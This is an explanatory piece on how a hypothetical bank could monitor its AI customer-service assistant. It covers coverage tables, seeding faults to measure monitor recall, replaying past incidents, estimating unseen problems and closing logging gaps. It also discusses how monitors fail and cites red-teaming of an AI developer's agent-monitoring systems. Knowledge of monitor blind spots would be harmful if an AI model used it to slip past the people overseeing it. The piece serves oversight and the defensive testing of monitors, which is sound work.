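A hypothetical bank has an AI assistant that answers questions about accounts, fees and cards. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. It uses a supplier's model, looks up answers in the bank's documents, and can block a lost card.

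The bank starts by listing every AI system in use. Purchase records will show the assistant, but they may not show an AI feature that a supplier has added to existing software, or the chatbot an employee uses on a personal account to summarise customers' letters. Participants in NIST's workshops described both problems. The bank can ask suppliers about new AI features at every release and search its network logs for traffic to chatbots. Chatbot use on personal phones won't appear in those logs, so an anonymous survey that promises no punishment will probably reveal more. This list is worth the time, because Anthropic's transcript search missed an incident when its own list was incomplete.

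Next, the bank lists the ways each system could cause harm. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that people who test AI concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook how it interacts with its users and the systems around it. The bank should therefore ask its complaint handlers, fraud investigators and lawyers as well as its engineers. An engineer will think of the system inventing fees, while a complaint handler may know that customers in debt tend to ask the wrong question and get a correct answer that doesn't help them.

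For each harm, the bank records what would reveal it, where the evidence is stored, what level triggers a review, who is responsible, and when someone last checked that the monitoring works.

| Failure | Signal | Log | Threshold | Owner | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: customers ask about things the documents don't cover | Share of questions with no matching document | Question topic and documents found | Over 6% in a day (normally 5%) | Data team | October 2026 |
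| Output quality: wrong answers about fees | Staff check 300 random answers a week against the price list | Question, answer, documents, model version | 12 or more errors (normally 6) | Customer service | November 2026 |
| Misuse: a fraudster tries to get into customers' accounts | One device used with several customers' accounts | Account, device and actions taken | Three accounts in a day | Fraud team | |

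An empty cell is a gap. Nobody has tested the fraud signal, so the bank doesn't know whether it works. A signal with no owner would be just as serious a gap, because the alert would go to nobody. One workshop participant asked NIST, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The owner should be someone who can declare an incident or reach someone who can, including at weekends.

The drift row covers only changes in what customers ask, so it can't catch concept drift. If the bank raises its overdraft fee and forgets to update a document, the weekly check against the current price list has to catch the error.

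The bank also has to work out how many errors should trigger an alert. If 2% of fee answers are normally wrong, a weekly sample of 300 will contain 12 or more errors by chance about once a year, so a threshold of 12 gives a tolerable rate of false alarms. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, the check has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change in any one week, and it takes three weeks to reach a 90% chance. If the bank thinks three weeks of wrong fee answers is too long, it has to check more answers or accept more false alarms.

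Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as a model update. The bank should review the rest of the table at the same times, since an update may create a failure that no row covers.

### Testing coverage that exists on paper

Filling in a table like this doesn't prove that the checks listed in it work. The empty checks in Wu's personal assistant, for example, would have looked fine in one.

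The bank can test its monitors by seeding faults, or planting problems on purpose, and counting how many the monitors catch. A small team writes 50 bad conversations and mixes them into the data the monitors read, with a hidden label so that staff can remove them afterwards. No customer sees them. If the monitors flag 31, the measured recall is 31/50 = 62%. With only 50 faults, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 74%. To narrow it to about five points either way, the bank would need roughly 360 faults.

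The average can hide a good deal.

| Seeded fault | Planted | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive answers | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Wrong fees | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Another customer's data disclosed | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Total | 50 | 31 | 62% |

The 62% also depends on the mix of faults that the testers chose. If 80% of real problems are wrong fees and the other two kinds make up 10% each, the monitors would catch 0.8 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 51% of them. The result for data disclosures most warrants action. Ten faults are too few to estimate the recall precisely, and it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, but even 40% would be poor for such a serious failure.

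When an organisation tests a monitor by planting faults, somebody other than the monitor's builders should write them, preferably using real complaints, because builders tend to choose faults that the monitor can catch. The test also needs harmless conversations, because a monitor that flags everything would otherwise score 100%.

The bank can also follow the seeded faults through the rest of the detection chain. If staff review 25 of the 31 flagged conversations within a day and treat 20 of those as incidents, then 20 of the 50 seeded faults, or 40%, end in a declaration. A better monitor would then fix only part of the problem. A test controller has to step in before anyone blocks a real account or calls the police.

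Replaying past incidents is a more realistic test. The bank runs its stored logs from each incident through its current monitors and records whether an alarm goes off and how soon. Of eight old incidents, the monitors might catch six in time and one too late. The bank might be unable to replay the eighth because of a gap in its logging, having never recorded which document the assistant had used. Replays overstate how well the monitors work if staff have since tuned them to those incidents. Cases from other companies make a harder test, and the call-centre scenario would suit a bank well.

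Neither test shows how managers will handle an ambiguous case. To practise this, Microsoft recommends at least one discussion exercise a year in which staff work through an AI incident with a new type of harm or an unclear cause. Majumdar and colleagues warn that testing becomes just for show unless someone tracks each finding, fixes it and checks the fix. A company can also bring in outsiders. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) identified weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring coverage.

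### Estimating what nobody noticed

Seeded faults measure how well monitors catch problems that someone thought of. To estimate how many real problems nobody has found, the bank can compare the problems found in two different ways. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that in one month the monitors find 40 serious problems, such as answers that cost a customer money, and users report 30. Twelve problems appear on both lists. The monitors therefore found 12 of the 30 problems that users reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the problems, the total is

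40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different problems, so about 42 of the estimated 100 went unseen. Because the numbers are small, chance alone could put the total anywhere between roughly 65 and 130.

The estimate requires the two channels to be independent, meaning that users are equally likely to report a problem whether or not the monitors can catch it. This is rarely quite true. Obvious failures tend to attract both alerts and complaints, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are actually 250 problems, 50 of them obvious and 200 subtle.

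| | Number | Found by monitors | Reported by users | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Subtle | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 250 | 40 | 30 | 12.5 |

The bank would calculate 40 × 30 / 12.5 = 96 and believe it had missed about 40 problems, when it had missed more than 190.

The estimate can also be too high. If the monitors mainly detect fraud and customers mainly complain about fees, the lists will hardly overlap. With only three problems in common, the estimate would be 400. The overlap also shrinks if staff fix problems so quickly after an alert that customers have nothing left to report. If the bank writes to everyone affected after an alert, some of them will complain because of the letter, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

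Making a separate estimate for each type of problem removes some of this bias, but each estimate then rests on even smaller numbers. Both channels also miss some harms, and comparing the two lists can't reveal these. For example, the assistant may wrongly tell a customer that she can't get help with her debts. She may never find out that this was wrong, and the conversation may look ordinary and polite to the monitors.

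Checking a random sample of conversations avoids the problem of independence, because staff don't choose which ones they read. But with 100 serious problems in 300,000 conversations a month, staff would have to read about 30,000 of them to find ten problems. The two-channel estimate takes almost no work by comparison, and even a biased estimate can show a manager that there are more problems than the 58 already known.

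### Closing the gaps

Organisations can close many gaps with little work. In Ganatra and colleagues' study of Microsoft's cloud services, the most common repair was adding an alert on existing data. Other gaps require new data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging inputs, outputs, the model version and its settings, and keeping a dated record of every change to the system. They also recommend making any tampering with the logs detectable.

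The bank should keep its logs for longer than its slowest-to-detect problems take to surface. If a customer discovers a wrong fee on an annual statement, six months of logs won't help. Keeping every conversation for two years would be excessive, so the bank might keep the full text for three months and, after that, only the topic, model version and documents used. Staff could still identify which customers got answers from a faulty document, though not exactly what the assistant told them. Microsoft advises settling such conflicts between privacy and investigation before an incident occurs.

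A complaint button beside each answer could attach the conversation and the model version automatically. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute, as one participant told NIST, because most people ignore them and those who respond are usually unhappy. The bank also has to catch complaints made by phone. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that people may not recognise an AI incident when it happens, so complaint handlers should ask whether the customer got the information from the assistant. The table should have a separate row for a sudden rise in complaints.

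Near misses give earlier warning. If one in 20 wrong promises costs a customer money, the bank could learn of the fault from the other 19, provided that staff who correct them also report them. Staff are more likely to report if the form takes a minute and nobody gets blamed.

Supplier contracts can close gaps that the bank can't close alone. A good contract would require the supplier to:

- announce model changes in advance and label each answer with the model version
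- report incidents affecting the bank within a fixed time
- provide logs and a contact who answers at night
- join an investigation even when its own part appears to be working.

The last term covers the call-centre scenario. The bank might also ask for a bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and other components in the product. The Japan AI Safety Institute supports such lists because they help locate a fault, but notes that they don't detect abnormal behaviour.

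A bank shouldn't assume that a supplier already does these things. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems, though the companies may do more than they publish. A small bank has little power to change a large supplier's contract, but it can still send the assistant the same 200 questions every morning and compare the answers, which would reveal many unannounced changes.

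A better signal is of little use if people then argue for days about whether to declare. A provisional declaration lets the person on duty start the response on suspicion, for 24 hours, after which the bank confirms or withdraws it. Doing so makes sense if

probability of a real incident × harm avoided > cost of acting

If switching off the assistant for a day costs $8,000 in extra staff, and a real fault would do $40,000 of harm in that time, the bank should act once it thinks a fault is more than 20% likely. If it can switch off just the answers about fees, at a cost of $1,000, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Finer control makes it sensible to act on weaker evidence. This is a stronger argument for controllability than the Japanese scenarios provide.

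Lawyers should help write the rule, because a provisional declaration may show that the bank was aware of an incident and so start a legal deadline. The bank should prepare a short first report to meet that deadline rather than avoid declaring.

### Which gaps to close first

The bank can't close every gap at once, so it should compare the harm each fix would prevent with what the fix costs. All the figures here are invented.

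| Gap | Missed incidents a year | Harm per incident | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented a year | Cost a year | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data disclosed | 2 | $200,000 | 60% | $240,000 | $60,000 | $4.00 |
| Wrong answers about fees | 400 | $150 | 50% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $3.00 |
| Questions about new products | 500 | $20 | 80% | $8,000 | $10,000 | $0.80 |

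Data disclosures rank first, but their estimated frequency is the least certain number in the table. If they happen once every five years instead of twice a year, the fix prevents only $24,000 of harm a year, or $0.40 per dollar spent, and ranks last. The estimate for wrong fee answers is much more certain because the bank sees so many of them. A cautious bank might fix the fee answers immediately and spend a little on finding out how often disclosures happen before it commits $60,000 a year to the disclosure fix.

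The calculation also has to count harm to customers, not only the bank's own losses. A wrong fee that the bank never refunds costs the bank nothing, so it would be at the bottom of a table of the bank's losses. The bank has to do any monitoring the law requires, whatever the ratio.

### Objections to more monitoring

Security teams often complain of alert fatigue, in which people get so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously. If the bank's table grows to 60 rows, and each row's monitor raises one false alarm a week that takes half an hour to review, reviewers lose 30 hours a week. Less urgent signals can therefore go into a weekly summary instead of each having its own alarm. Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicate alerts and ranking the rest, but would forbid any filter that hides severe alerts or new types of alert. The bank can also retire monitors that never find anything,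 after seeding a fault to check that the problem they detect isn't just rare.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. Participants told NIST that some organisations avoid monitoring because it costs too much, and that long tasks by AI agents are especially burdensome to monitor. Rao and colleagues also quote researchers who expect developers to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by using a slightly weaker model that people can still monitor. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants companies to budget for AI incidents every year. It cites an estimate that incident response takes 10% to 15% of cybersecurity budgets, but gives no figure for AI.

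An organisation should count the cost of monitoring when deciding whether to use a system. If the assistant saves the bank $100,000 a year and adequate monitoring costs $120,000, the assistant isn't worth having. A small organisation can still afford the coverage table and a complaints form, and it can limit its assistant to questions where a wrong answer does little harm.

More logging also means storing more private information. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what the bank needs to detect and document incidents, and replacing names with codes, although they acknowledge that attackers can sometimes work out who the people are. The bank can also check its logs against its table and drop any that serve no row. A search for unapproved AI tools could turn into surveillance of everything employees do online, which is another reason to start with the survey.

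Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. If managers get credit for a table without empty cells, staff can fill the cells with monitors that detect nothing. A target for recall on seeded faults encourages staff to seed faults that are easy to detect.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend setting targets for the average time to detect incidents, but this average leaves out incidents that haven't been detected. Suppose the bank has found nine incidents, each after one day, and a thorough search then finds one that went unnoticed for 191 days. The average rises from one day to 20, although the bank now knows more. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping that average low would do better not to search. The bank should therefore report old incidents separately and give credit for finding them.
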